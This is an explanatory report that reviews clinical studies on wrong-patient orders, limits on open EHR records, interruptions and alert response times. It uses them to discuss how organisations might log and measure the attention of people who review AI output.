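Adelman and colleagues validated the measure in 2010 through the same phone interviews. Garrod and colleagues put its positive predictive value at 76.2%, so about three in four flagged events were real wrong-patient orders. That figure doesn't show how many errors the measure misses, because researchers phoned only clinicians whose orders it had flagged.

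The most serious omission is errors that nobody catches. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, but argue that near misses are up to 100 times as common as errors that reach patients and follow the same causal pathway. Near misses are common enough to make trials possible, but the shared pathway is harder to accept without evidence, because a clinician who cancels an order within ten minutes was attentive enough to notice the mistake. Garrod and colleagues found very little research on how clinicians spot their own errors.

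Spector and colleagues extend the method to other mistakes by looking at which part of the order changed. If the clinician picks a different drug or test for the same patient, the first choice was probably wrong. If only the dose or frequency changes, the original dose or frequency was probably wrong. In one year, clinicians in their health system placed 21.4 million orders and cancelled 385,965 of them within 30 minutes. About 3% of the cancelled orders were wrong-patient events, and 29% were followed by an order for the same patient with a changed detail.

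Longer time limits find more events but are slightly less accurate. Spector and colleagues compared two versions of a measure of orders with the wrong frequency. The strict version allowed 5 minutes to cancel an order and 2 to reorder, while the looser one allowed 30 and 10. The strict version found 5,643 events and was right in 90% of those they checked. The looser version was right in 86% but found 13,186 events, so a trial using it would need fewer than half as many orders to detect the same effect.

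A similar search could find reviewers of AI output who approve a case and reverse the decision a few minutes later. It would miss reviewers who approve the AI system's mistake and move on, which is the failure that matters most in oversight. Finding those cases requires tests with planted errors or a second review of a sample of cases.

### The 2019 trial

Adelman and a larger team ran their trial at Montefiore Medical Center in New York from October 2015 to April 2017 and published the results in 2019. They randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians to two versions of the EHR. The restricted version let 1,669 clinicians open only one record at a time, while the other 1,687 could open up to four. Together, the two groups placed 12.1 million orders for 543,490 patients.

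The researchers grouped the orders into about 4.5 million order sessions, each a run of orders by one clinician for one patient. This prevented a doctor who entered six orders in the wrong record from counting as six separate mistakes. They then counted the sessions that contained at least one retract-and-reorder event:

| Setting | Wrong-patient sessions per 100,000, limit of one | Wrong-patient sessions per 100,000, limit of four | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Sessions with one record open, limit of four |
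|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90.7 | 88.0 | 1.03 (0.90 to 1.20) | 66.2% |
| Emergency department | 157.8 | 161.3 | 1.00 (0.83 to 1.20) | 34.5% |
| Inpatient | 185.6 | 185.1 | 0.99 (0.89 to 1.11) | 53.7% |
| Outpatient | 7.9 | 8.2 | 0.94 (0.70 to 1.28) | 83.4% |

An odds ratio below 1 would favour the one-record limit. For events this rare, the odds ratio is almost the same as the ratio of the two error rates. The overall result is close to 1, and the difference was not significant in any setting. Error rates differed far more between settings than between the two groups, with inpatient rates over 20 times those in outpatient clinics.

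The last column of the table shows that clinicians who could open four records had only one open in about two-thirds of their sessions, which weakens the test. In those sessions they worked under the same conditions as the restricted group, so any harm from having several records open could appear only in the remaining third.

### How much harm the trial could have missed

The effect of this dilution can be calculated. Suppose that having several records open multiplies the risk of a wrong-patient order by *k*, and that all sessions would otherwise carry the same risk. Several records were open in 33.8% of the unrestricted group's sessions, so the expected ratio of the restricted group's error rate to the unrestricted group's is:

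1 ÷ (1 + 0.338 × (*k* − 1))

If having several records open doubles the risk, *k* is 2 and the ratio is 1 ÷ 1.338, or about 0.75. The trial excludes a doubling, because 0.75 is well below its confidence interval, which starts at 0.90. If the risk rises by 25%, the ratio is about 0.92, which is within the interval. The largest increase compatible with the interval is about a third.

Repeating the calculation for each setting gives limits of 31% in the emergency department and 27% for inpatients. In outpatient clinics, where clinicians rarely had several records open, the risk could more than triple without the trial detecting it.

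The assumption of equal underlying risk is doubtful. Within the unrestricted group, errors rose with the number of records open, but Adelman told Columbia University Irving Medical Center that this association largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for where clinicians worked. Outpatient clinicians tended to have one record open and made few errors, while hospital and emergency clinicians had more open and made more errors. Adelman suspects that having several records open is a sign of a busy workplace, and that the busyness causes the errors.

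If sessions with several records open are riskier for other reasons, the trial is more sensitive than the simple calculation suggests. Its sensitivity depends on the share of errors that would have happened in those sessions even with one record open. If that share is half, a 25% increase in risk gives a ratio of 0.89, just outside the confidence interval. But those sessions could instead be less risky, since clinicians may close their other records before placing difficult orders and keep several open only for routine ones. If the share were only a tenth, even a doubling of risk would give a ratio of 0.91, which the trial could not exclude.

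Differences between settings suggest greater sensitivity, but the evidence within each setting is less clear. EP Monthly's *EHR Multitasking in the ED*, a commentary for emergency doctors, reports that unrestricted clinicians in emergency and inpatient units made significantly fewer errors when they had one record open. But errors did not rise steadily with each additional record, and emergency clinicians made more with three open than with four. Clinicians chose how many records to open, so even within one department this comparison may reflect differences between busy and quiet shifts.

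False alarms dilute the result further. If a quarter of the flagged events were not real errors and occurred equally often in both groups, a doubling of risk would give a ratio of about 0.80 instead of 0.75. The trial would still rule out a doubling, but the largest increase it could miss would rise from about 33% to 44%.

The trial also excluded clinicians whose work requires access to several records at once, according to MedPath's *Risk of Wrong-Patient Errors With Multiple Records Open*, a copy of the trial's registry entry. These clinicians are among the people for whom the question matters most.

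Some accounts of the trial go further than its results. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which funded the research, quotes Adelman in *Leveraging Health IT to Test Solutions That Are Replicable, Scalable* as saying that "having multiple EHRs open simultaneously does not increase wrong-patient orders". The published conclusion was more cautious and included the caveat that clinicians in the unrestricted group placed most orders with a single record open, which limited the study's power to test that claim.

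Other studies of the limit have the same problem. Kannampallil, Manning and Chestek (2018), in *Effect of number of open charts on intercepted wrong-patient medication orders*, followed an emergency department for six years as its limit on open records went from four to two and back to four. Neither change significantly affected the number of errors. Myronuk's review covers that study, the 2019 trial and three others, none of which found a significant difference. The combined odds ratio for the three studies with enough data was 1.02, with an interval from 0.90 to 1.15.

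Allowing clinicians to open several records at once can raise the risk by at most 15%, but Myronuk treats this as a bound on the effect of working with several open. If clinicians in all three studies had several records open as rarely as those in the 2019 trial, in a third of sessions, a 44% rise in risk in those sessions could produce a 15% rise across all sessions.

### The end of the rule, and the workarounds

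A hospital deciding whether to impose a limit needs to know the effect of allowing more than one record to be open, and the trial gives fairly clear evidence on that. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* that they removed the one-record recommendation from the revised national guide because the trial and several non-randomised studies had found no benefit. The checklist in ONC's *Patient Identification* (2025) no longer contains it. The new guide puts more weight on displaying patients' photographs in the EHR, which two large studies had linked to fewer wrong-patient orders.

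The limit also had drawbacks. *Clinician Experience of Electronic Health Record Configurations Displaying 1 vs 4 Records* (Southern, Applebaum and colleagues, 2019) reports the researchers' late 2017 survey of the trial's clinicians about the version they had used. The survey received 1,236 responses, a rate of 43.2%. Among those who knew which version they had, 96.2% of the unrestricted group were satisfied with it, compared with 42.7% of the restricted group. Only 32.0% of the restricted group agreed that they could easily complete their work during their shift, compared with 77.6% of the unrestricted group.

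Some restricted clinicians found ways around the limit. They used colleagues' logins, opened the EHR on several computers, kept paper notes, copied text between records and gave orders verbally. These accounts came from free-text survey answers, which don't measure how common each workaround was. The workarounds complicate the trial because some clinicians in the one-record group were working with several records. If that happened in a tenth of their sessions, a doubling of risk would give a ratio of about 0.82.

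Shared logins make an audit log especially unreliable. Suppose Dr Khan, who may open only one record at a time, has patient A's record open and uses Dr Lee's login on the next computer to open patient B's. The log then shows two doctors with one record each, when one doctor was working on both patients. If Khan orders patient A's drug in patient B's record by mistake, cancels it, and enters it correctly under Khan's own login, the measure misses the error because the log lists the two orders under different doctors. An investigator tracing any harm from the first order would also be led to Lee.

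HIPAA's requirement that every user have a unique name or number can't prevent this, since the log records the account, not the person at the keyboard. Verbal orders cause a similar problem when the clinician who types the order didn't make the decision.

A limit can therefore make the record less accurate while appearing to succeed. If an organisation caps its AI reviewers at one open case, the log may show perfect compliance even though some reviewers are opening extra cases under borrowed accounts. Before relying on the figures, the organisation should check for signs of this, such as one account active on two distant computers, or activity under the login of someone who is off shift.

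### Recording the actual number

If the trial had stored only each clinician's limit, its main result would have been the same, but the dilution would have been invisible. We can see it only because the EHR also captured how many records were open when a clinician placed an order. An oversight record needs the same information for every decision.

The permitted maximum is a poor substitute for the number of cases a reviewer actually had open. Two reviewers might both be allowed ten open cases, but one might finish each case before opening the next while the other keeps eight open all afternoon. An average is not much better, because it can hide large differences between settings. In the trial, 66.2% of sessions overall had one record open, but the share was about a third in emergency departments and more than four-fifths in outpatient clinics.

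The count should cover everything the person has open, on all computers and in all windows. The old guide's limit applied to "the same computer", and a separate count for each computer would miss clinicians who used a second one. The log should also list which cases were open and when the reviewer last did something in each, because a case left open since morning probably takes less attention than one the reviewer was reading a minute ago. For someone supervising several AI agents, the number waiting for an answer may matter more than the total number running.

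In the trial, the association between concurrency and errors largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for setting. An analyst whose log holds only the number of open cases could therefore blame those cases for the effects of a busy department. Recording the type of work and the number of cases waiting would help to separate the effects of concurrency from those of the department.

It is easy to make the same mistake after a single incident. Adelman suggests that the belief in the one-record rule may have begun with clinicians who looked into their own wrong-patient orders and noticed that they had several records open. In the trial's emergency departments, unrestricted clinicians had several records open in 65.5% of all sessions. Even if concurrency had no effect, a doctor there who investigated a mistake would find several records open about two times in three. An investigator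 can learn from the number of cases open during a bad decision only by comparing it with the number open during the same reviewer's good decisions, so the log has to record both.

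## Interruptions: secure messages, switching between patients and orders for the wrong patient

In the phone interviews of 2013, clinicians blamed interruptions for about four in five of their wrong-patient orders. An audit log can seldom confirm this, because it shows that a doctor left patient A's record for patient B's but not why. Researchers have therefore studied switches between patients and text messages between colleagues, both of which hospital software records. Wrong-patient orders are somewhat more common when either is frequent, but it is unclear how much of this comes from interruptions and how much from busy days on which clinicians place more orders.

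### What the log counts as a switch

Hospital researchers count attention switches as in the example of reviewer 14, with patients in place of claims. Xia, Lew and colleagues (2025), in *Association Between Conversational Multitasking and Clinician Work Behaviors*, ignore a change of patient if more than five minutes separate the two log entries, because they treat such a gap as the end of the session. Suppose a doctor is working in patient A's record:

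| What happens next | Was the doctor interrupted? | Switches counted |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor finishes with A and opens the record of B, the next patient on the list | No | 1 |
| A message about B appears, and the doctor opens B's record, replies and returns to A's | Yes | 2 |
| A nurse asks about B, and the doctor answers from memory and carries on with A | Yes | 0 |
| An emergency takes the doctor away for six minutes, and the doctor comes back and opens B's record | Yes | 0 |

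The count includes a switch the doctor made voluntarily and leaves out two of the three interruptions. One of those two was the longest, which gave the doctor the most time to forget where they had stopped working on patient A.

Xia and colleagues found a median of 107 switches between patients a day among hospital clinicians who spent a median of 307 minutes in the EHR, or about one switch every three minutes. *Effect of clinician attention switching on workload and wrong-patient errors* reports intensive care medians of 57 per shift for senior doctors and 60 for nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Much of this switching is ordinary work, since a doctor responsible for ten patients has to move between their records.

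In *Evaluation of Attention Switching and Duration of Electronic Inbox Work*, Lieu, Warton and colleagues (2021) defined a switch differently, as a move into or out of inbox work. They studied 1,275 primary care doctors in California for a month and assigned every second to inbox work, other work in the EHR, or time away from the EHR. If a doctor opened a patient's message, checked the patient's record, placed an order and replied, the whole sequence counted as inbox work and contained no switches.

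The doctors made an average of 79 such switches on a full workday. More than half were between the inbox and time away from the EHR, and their count depends heavily on the inactivity threshold. Lieu and colleagues generally treated a gap of 45 seconds or more as time away, but allowed 120 seconds before a reply to a patient because the log did not record typing. A doctor who read a long test result for 50 seconds without clicking could therefore be counted as leaving the inbox and returning, which would add two switches.

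Lieu and colleagues acknowledge that their log could not separate interruptions from doctors' own decisions to change task. Because doctors who spent longer on the inbox had more chances to switch, the researchers also calculated how many separate sittings each message took. Doctors who split their messages into more sittings spent slightly less time on the inbox, an estimated 62 minutes a day compared with 66 for those who split them less. Returning to a case several times is therefore not by itself a sign of inefficient work.

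### Secure messages and wrong-patient orders

Messages seem a better measure of interruptions than switches between patients because they come from someone else and are timestamped. *Secure Messaging Use and Wrong-Patient Ordering Errors Among Inpatient Clinicians* (Lou, Lew and colleagues, 2024) examines a messaging system built into the EHR at 14 hospitals in Missouri and Illinois. Messages appeared as a pop-up window on a computer or a notification on a phone.

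The data covered 3,239 clinicians over three months and 75,546 clinician-days. Lou and colleagues looked for retract-and-reorder events, the sign of a wrong-patient order used in the trial of open records, and found them on 295 clinician-days, or 0.4%. They then estimated how the odds of such a day changed with several features of the work:

| Comparison | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
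| 61 messages a day against none, all clinicians | 1.10 (1.01 to 1.20) |
| The same, attending physicians | 1.20 (1.02 to 1.42) |
| The same, nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 1.18 (1.00 to 1.40) |
| The same, trainee doctors | 0.91 (0.74 to 1.12) |
| 39 ordering sessions a day against 6 | 2.65 (2.33 to 3.02) |
| 10 patients a day against 3 | 0.92 (0.78 to 1.08) |

Each comparison is between the 25th and 75th percentiles. The overall association with messages is small. Clinicians had an event on about 39 of every 10,000 workdays, and a 10% increase would add roughly four more such days.

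The difference between roles is harder to explain. Trainees handled the most messages, with a median of 41 a day compared with 8 for attending physicians, but their message volume showed no association with errors. Lou and colleagues suggest that people who message constantly may be less easily disrupted, or that trainees use messages differently. The trainees' result is based on only 81 days with an event, and its confidence interval includes the overall estimate of 1.10, so it is weak evidence that messages don't affect trainees' errors.

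### Errors need a count of opportunities

Errors were much more strongly associated with the number of ordering sessions than with the number of messages, probably mainly because each session is another chance to order for the wrong patient. The number of patients had no clear association with errors once the model included ordering sessions.

An error count can mislead without a count of the opportunities for error. Suppose a reviewer wrongly decides 1 of 50 cases on a quiet day and 3 of 200 on a busy one. The busy day has three times as many errors but a lower error rate, 1.5% compared with 2%. An organisation that looked only at the totals might blame the extra errors on the messages the reviewer received that day.

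Lou and colleagues adjusted for the number of ordering sessions, but perhaps not completely. If every session carried the same small risk, 39 sessions would carry 6.5 times the risk of 6, but the odds ratio was only 2.65. That ratio implies that each extra session raises the odds by about 3%, even though going from one session to two doubles the opportunities for error. If clinicians also receive more messages on days when they place more orders, the estimate for messages could include some of the effect of ordering. The 2019 trial of open records avoided this problem by reporting errors per 100,000 order sessions.

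Attention switching has a similar problem. A retract-and-reorder event normally includes a switch, because the second order is for another patient, so a clinician who stays in one record all day cannot produce an event. The intensive care study measured switches per 100 logged actions, to allow for longer shifts containing more switches. The rate of wrong-patient events was 25% higher at 8.6 switches per 100 actions than at 4.0 (confidence interval 3% to 47%). The event's own switch, one extra among 57, would not explain the whole association.

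### Do the messages cause the errors?

Messages could cause errors by interrupting clinicians in the middle of an order. Lou and colleagues cite research in which the median response time was about two minutes, which suggests that many clinicians stop what they are doing to reply. But deteriorating patients also lead to messages, urgent orders and hurried decisions. In that case the messages would be a sign of a difficult day but wouldn't cause the errors.

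The analysis adjusted for age, sex, role, number of patients and number of ordering sessions, and allowed for differences between individual clinicians and between clinical services, such as intensive care. It could not adjust for how sick or complicated the patients were, partly because about 30% of messages were not linked to a patient. It estimated the number of patients from how many the clinician had signed notes for. The data also left out telephone calls, and Health Imaging's *Some communication platforms bring more disruptions than improvements to workflows* reports research in which heavier use of secure messaging may have increased them.

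Some messages from colleagues may even have prompted clinicians to correct their errors. A retract-and-reorder event is an error that the clinician caught, so these messages would increase the number of recorded events without any increase in mistakes. Lou and colleagues raise this possibility but could not check it because they did not have the text of the messages.

Timing could help separate these explanations. The study compared whole days, so a message at 4 pm counted towards an error at 9 am. A closer test would compare the minutes before each wrong-patient order with the minutes before the same clinician's correct orders on the same day. If messages cause errors by interrupting orders, they should cluster just before the errors.

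In a 2014 study of radiologists in training, Balint and colleagues obtained the start and end times of calls on nine telephone extensions over a year (AuntMinnie, *Hold the phone*) and compared them with quality-assurance records (AHRQ PSNet, *Do telephone call interruptions have an impact on radiology resident diagnostic accuracy*). Shifts with and without discrepant reports had nearly the same total number of calls, but trainees averaged 4.23 calls in the hour before a discrepant report, compared with 3.24 otherwise (Patient Safety Solutions, *What's New in the Patient Safety World*). A daily count would have hidden most of this difference. Even an hourly comparison can't rule out busyness as the explanation, since an hour with more calls may also bring more scans to read.

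### Several conversations at once

Xia and colleagues used data from the same hospitals and months to ask whether overlapping conversations mattered independently of the number of messages. They treated a conversation as active from the clinician's first message activity in it that day until their last, then counted the active conversations in each minute. If one conversation ran from 8:30 to 11:00, a second from 8:40 to 10:30 and a third from 9:30 to 11:30, the day's maximum would be three.

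Days with more overlap had more switching and more EHR time, even after adjustment for the number of messages and patients:

| Maximum number of conversations at once | Extra switches between patients | Extra minutes in the EHR |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.5 | 20.3 |
| 3 | 26.7 | 38.0 |
| 4 or more | 41.6 | 54.8 |

The comparison is with days without overlapping conversations. More time in the EHR gives more opportunities to switch, but it probably doesn't explain all the extra switching. At the typical rate of 107 switches in 307 minutes, an extra 54.8 minutes would add about 19 switches, less than half of the 41.6 extra switches in the table.

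This still doesn't show that the conversations caused the switching. A patient whose care needs a lot of coordination can lead to more of both. The analysis also did not adjust for shift length. The measure counts a conversation as active for hours if the clinician reads one message in the morning and another in the afternoon, and Xia and colleagues accept that clinicians may have forgotten some of these conversations in between.

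The results for trainees complicate the idea that messages lead to errors by increasing switching between patients. Trainees had the largest increase in switching, with 62 extra switches on days with four or more conversations at once, but they were also the group in which messages had no association with wrong-patient orders. Either the estimate of trainees' errors is too imprecise to show the effect, or extra switching does not reliably lead to wrong-patient orders.

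### What observers see

Observers can record the spoken questions and telephone calls that never reach the EHR. Henreid, Ioannides and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Visualizing Emergency Physician Workflow*, followed 20 emergency doctors for a shift each. The doctors spent a median of 27% of the shift with patients, 16% talking to staff, 10% on the telephone and 34% at the computer, which is about the share an EHR log would have covered.

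Shan, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *Workflow interruption and nurses' mental workload in electronic health record tasks*, report that nurses at a hospital in China were interrupted 14 times per hour of EHR work, with 2,871 interruptions over 145 shifts. Fellow nurses caused 36% of the interruptions and patients 27%, while telephones and equipment alarms caused only 4%. In 29% of cases, the nurse dealt with the interruption while continuing the original task, which might leave no gap in a log.

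The interruption rate depends on what counts as EHR work. A nurse's EHR tasks took an average of 85 minutes per shift, including 52 minutes of switching to other tasks. Dividing the same interruptions by the remaining 33 minutes gives about 36 per hour. Comparing rates between workplaces requires knowing which denominator each observer used.

The observer also recorded 158 errors and near errors, 68% of which the nurses corrected themselves. The definition was broad and included slow logins as well as wrong patient data. Nurses who switched tasks more often had slightly more errors (r = 0.18), but they also spent longer on the tasks. With task time held constant, the published correlations imply a correlation of about −0.04. This adjustment may remove part of a real effect, because interruptions lengthen the task, but it shows how easily a longer task can be mistaken for a more error-prone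 one.

Interruptions were less frequent among hospital paediatricians in Germany. In *Workflow interruptions and mental workload in hospital pediatricians*, Weigl, Müller and colleagues (2014) counted 1,353 in 286 hours, or 4.7 per hour. Fellow doctors and nurses caused 60% of them, and telephones and pagers 16%. When interruptions were more frequent, the doctors reported more frustration but lower mental demands. Weigl and colleagues suggest that frequent interruptions may keep doctors away from difficult work, or that a colleague's interruption may solve a problem.

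Observation has limits too. Two observers in the German study agreed substantially but not perfectly, with a kappa of 0.63, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Observers also can't tell whether a noise or nearby conversation affected someone who showed no reaction. In a radiology reporting room, such events made up 43% of potential disruptions before staff changed the room to reduce interruptions, according to *Simple changes to the reporting environment produce a large reduction*.

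In *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work*, Klanjšek, Marin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies and found only one that directly examined task errors. They conclude that the evidence does not establish that distractions in emergency departments harm patients.

### Experiments that control the interruptions

The clearest evidence that interruptions cause errors comes from a simulated intensive care room in Australia. For *Interruptions to intensive care nurses and clinical errors and procedural failures*, Santomauro, Powell and colleagues (2021) asked 70 nurses to prepare drugs and give them to a dummy patient. They assigned the nurses alternately to two equal groups, one that received 3 interruptions and one that was due to receive 12. The 12-interruption group made twice as many clinical errors, such as giving the wrong dose (confidence interval for the ratio 1.41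 to 2.83).

Santomauro and colleagues checked whether the extra interruptions had created more opportunities for error. One interruption, a call reporting that the patient's blood sugar had dropped, required a change to the insulin dose that the other group never had to make. Excluding errors that resulted directly from this call reduced the difference in errors between the groups but did not eliminate it. The two groups also completed a similar number of tasks correctly, so the heavily interrupted nurses did not appear to make more errors merely because they had more to do.

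The nurses' workload ratings on the NASA Task Load Index did not differ significantly between the groups. A questionnaire at the end of a shift could therefore miss interruptions that make errors more likely. The effect may differ in size in ordinary work, because the researchers designed the interruptions to be hard to ignore and timed them for the middle of a task.

Experiments on diagnosis, which is closer to reviewing AI output, give mixed results. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* reports three experiments in which interruptions did not reduce doctors' accuracy. In *Distraction in diagnostic radiology*, an experiment on reading scans, interruptions slowed radiologists by impairing their memory of which parts of the image they had already searched.

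*The impact of interruptions on chest radiograph interpretation* found that interrupted radiologists were more likely to call a chest X-ray normal. They became less accurate on images with subtle abnormalities and more accurate on normal ones. If interruptions also make reviewers of AI output more likely to approve it, overall accuracy could stay high, or even improve, while reviewers miss more of the AI system's mistakes.

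### What review software can record

Review software can log the interruptions it creates and some of their effects. For others, an organisation would need another system's records or the reviewer's account:

| Interruption | Possible record | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A message or alert in the review tool | The tool's log of when it appeared and when the reviewer opened it | Whether an unopened alert distracted the reviewer |
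| An urgent case that the tool puts in front of the current one | The tool's log of both cases | How much of the first case the reviewer remembered afterwards |
| A crash or forced logout | The tool's error log | How much work the reviewer had to repeat |
| A telephone call | The phone system's log | Whether the call was about the case on screen |
| A message in a separate chat program | That program's log | Whether the reviewer read the notification without opening it |
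| A colleague's question in person | The reviewer's note | Interruptions the reviewer forgot or chose not to report |

Telephone records capture only some interruptions. In AuntMinnie's *Radiologists face constant interruptions during daily work*, a researcher who found calls arriving as often as every three minutes notes that the data omitted questions asked in person. Combining phone records with audit trails also requires matching clocks and a reliable link between each phone and its user. If the phone system's clock is two minutes fast, a call that interrupted a decision can appear to have started after it.

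To record spoken interruptions, the tool could ask reviewers what caused the gap when they return to an unfinished case after a long time. Answering should take one click, since a longer form would be another interruption. The reviewer should answer before anyone knows whether the decision was wrong, because a reviewer under investigation has a reason to blame an interruption. Spoken questions that cause no gap would still go unrecorded unless the reviewer chose to note them.

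The log should also show whether an interruption came during a case or between cases. Lou and colleagues cite research suggesting that interruptions cause the least mental burden just after a person finishes a task, and propose holding messages until a clinician signs an order or closes a record. Review software could similarly hold non-urgent messages until the reviewer finishes a case. If it did this for a randomly chosen half of the cases, and the organisation planted known errors in both halves, the difference in catch rates would show whether the messages were causing missed errors.

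A reviewer can miss an AI system's error only where the system has made one, so analysts should divide missed errors by the number of errors the system made, not by the number of cases reviewed. Suppose the system is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases one month and 40 of 1,000 the next, and the reviewer misses 5 of those errors in the first month and 10 in the second. The number of missed errors has doubled, but the reviewer caught three-quarters of the system's errors in both months. If messages also doubled in the second month, an analyst who divided missed errors by cases reviewed might blame the messages for an increase caused by the AI system becoming less accurate.

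## Decision latency: how long clinicians look at automated alerts

A pop-up alert is a message in the electronic health record that stops a clinician from continuing until they respond. A doctor who orders two drugs that interact might have to change the order or override the warning. Hospitals have logged these responses for more than 20 years, so alerts are an early and well-measured case of a person accepting or rejecting a machine's recommendation. In these logs, clinicians often respond within two or three seconds, but the logs don't show whether they ignored the alert, recognised it or correctly decided that it didn't matter.

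Overriding a pop-up alert is often the easiest response, because it lets the doctor carry on with the order, whereas overriding an AI tool usually takes extra effort. Quick responses therefore tend to be overrides when reviewing alerts, but acceptances when reviewing AI recommendations. In both cases, the response that takes more effort is better evidence that the reviewer was paying attention.

### Calculating dwell time

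Researchers call the decision latency of an alert its dwell time. McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues introduced the measure in *Alert dwell time* (2016). The paper showed that hospitals could calculate it from old log files by subtracting the time an alert appeared from the time the prescriber closed it. For 25,965 drug-interaction alerts at a US children's hospital, the median was 8 seconds and the range was 1 to 4,913 seconds. Trainee doctors took longer than other prescribers. In *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*, Baysari, Zheng and colleagues reported a median of 7 seconds for frequent alerts and 11 seconds for those that appeared only once.

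Such short times need precise timestamps. Suppose an alert appears at 1.9 seconds past the minute and the doctor closes it 1.2 seconds later, at 3.1 seconds. A log that drops fractions of a second gives a dwell time of 2 seconds. An alert open from 1.0 to 2.9 seconds lasted longer, but the same log gives a dwell time of 1 second.

*Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (Elias, Peterson and colleagues, 2019) used timestamps in tenths of a second to study the 75 most common pop-up alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics over 17 months. Clinicians closed 67% of inpatient alerts and 39% of outpatient alerts in under 3 seconds. The study left out drug-interaction alerts because the software could not timestamp them, so its results are not directly comparable with the 8-second median from the children's hospital.

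Clinicians spent longer on alerts about patient safety (a median of 5.2 seconds) and on alerts that needed more than one click (6.7 seconds). They may slow down when an alert matters, but safety alerts were also rarer and more likely to require a typed answer or a changed order. Each safety alert appeared about 52 times a month on average across the health system, compared with well over a thousand times for each of the others. Typing an answer takes several seconds, even for someone who hasn't read the question properly.

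### What a three-second response can mean

A clinician who closes an alert in three seconds may not have read it, may have recognised it from earlier occasions, or may have read it and correctly judged that it didn't apply to the patient. Doctors also differ in how they treat alerts. Among the 33 who answered a survey for *A Late Attempt to Involve End Users*, one always read them, another scanned them quickly, and a third ignored them all but checked each prescription independently, as they had done on paper. Short dwell times would make that third doctor look careless even if they prescribed carefully.

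Comparing an alert's length with the time it was open can help show whether a clinician read it all. One of the Duke alerts had seven words: "Patient's eyes are dilated. Please offer sunglasses." At four words a second, a typical reading speed, that takes less than two seconds to read. A 26-word warning about giving an anticoagulant to a patient with an epidural takes more than six. A clinician who closes the longer warning in three seconds can't have read all of it at that speed, but may have recognised it from the first few words.

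Response times fall as an alert becomes familiar. Duke introduced an alert about uncontrolled blood pressure during the study, and Elias and colleagues found that its median dwell time fell from 10 seconds in the first two months to 6 in the third. *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override* (2022) examined a new alert that prompted doctors at a hospital campus in Singapore to reconsider urinary catheters that had been in place for a long time. The average response time fell from 5.9 seconds on a doctor's first exposure to 2.4 on the 60th.

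| Time to close | Duke, inpatient alerts | Duke, outpatient alerts | Singapore, catheter alert (dismissals only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 second | Not reported | Not reported | 13.2% |
| Under 2 seconds | 26.4% | 9.0% | 56.9% |
| Under 3 seconds | 67.4% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Under 4 seconds | 80.1% | 62.2% | Not reported |

A small change in the cut-off for "too fast" greatly changes how many responses an auditor would flag. With a cut-off of 2 seconds, an auditor would flag responses to about a quarter of Duke's inpatient alerts. Raising it to 3 seconds would increase that share to two-thirds.

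Faster responses could come from efficient recognition or from a habit of dismissing alerts. Researchers often treat a high override rate as a sign that an alert is irrelevant, but *Alert override as a habitual behavior* (2017) argues that this wrongly assumes clinicians read the alert before rejecting it. The Singapore researchers tried to measure habit with a score that starts at 0 and changes after every response:

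new score = old score + *r* × (*a* − old score)

Here *a* is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 otherwise, and *r* is how fast the habit forms. With *r* at 0.1, ten dismissals in a row raise the score from 0 to 0.65, and one answered alert then lowers it to 0.59. A one-standard-deviation increase in the score raised the odds of dismissing the next alert by 64% to 81%, depending on the value of *r*. The analysis accounted for stable differences between doctors.

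The score is a weighted average of past responses, so it would also rise for a doctor who repeatedly had a good reason to dismiss the alert. The catheter alert reappeared whenever doctors opened the record until someone answered it, so they saw it about eight times per patient on average. A doctor who decided on Monday that the patient needed the catheter could reasonably dismiss the alert within a second on Tuesday.

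Repeated alerts also inflate the override rate. Doctors dismissed 91.2% of the 66,049 alerts, but they answered about 5,800, an average of three per patient. The dismissal rate therefore doesn't mean that doctors failed to consider the catheter in 91% of patients.

### Whether the overrides were right

Experts can review patients' charts to judge whether clinicians were right to override an alert. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) covered 23 studies of overrides, many of which used this method. The share of overrides that experts judged appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%. For drug-interaction alerts alone, it was 0% in one intensive care study and 84% in another.

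The type of alert accounts for some of this variation. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, researchers sampled 496 drug-interaction overrides from the 62 primary care prescribers who overrode most often, and judged 68% appropriate. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* used a similar chart review for 300 overridden warnings about drugs that can harm the kidneys. Poly and colleagues report that 29% of those overrides were appropriate. An analyst who knows only that a doctor overrode an alert in two seconds can't tell whether the override was probably appropriate.

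In one intensive care study in the review, researchers found 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

A correct override doesn't prove that the clinician read the alert. If 95% of alerts are irrelevant, a doctor who closes them all unread will be right 95% of the time. To find out whether faster responses are worse, experts would have to rate fast and slow responses to the same alert, including alerts that required action. Elias and colleagues could not link dwell time to changes in care.

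Baysari and colleagues tested the link between speed and accuracy in an experiment with 127 students. The students used prescribing software to place 60 orders, during which they saw 6, 30 or 48 alerts. They all then placed 20 more orders with the same ten alerts:

| Alerts in the first 60 orders | Median dwell time on the final ten alerts | Correct responses to those alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15.6 seconds | 86.7% |
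| 30 | 10.8 seconds | 91.1% |
| 48 | 10.2 seconds | 86.2% |

Students who had seen more alerts responded faster but were no less accurate, and dwell time did not predict whether a response was correct. This is good evidence that a fall in dwell time from 15 seconds to 10 need not be harmful. It's much weaker evidence about responses under 3 seconds, because even in the fastest group only a quarter of dwell times were below about 5.4 seconds. The students also had little clinical knowledge and received no feedback on their answers.

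Accuracy depended more on which response was correct. The odds of a correct response were 4.5 times as high when the student needed to override the alert as when they needed to cancel the order, which meant leaving the assigned task incomplete. Reviewers of AI output could show the same pattern if approving a case finishes it and rejecting it creates more work.

### Why very long times usually mean absence

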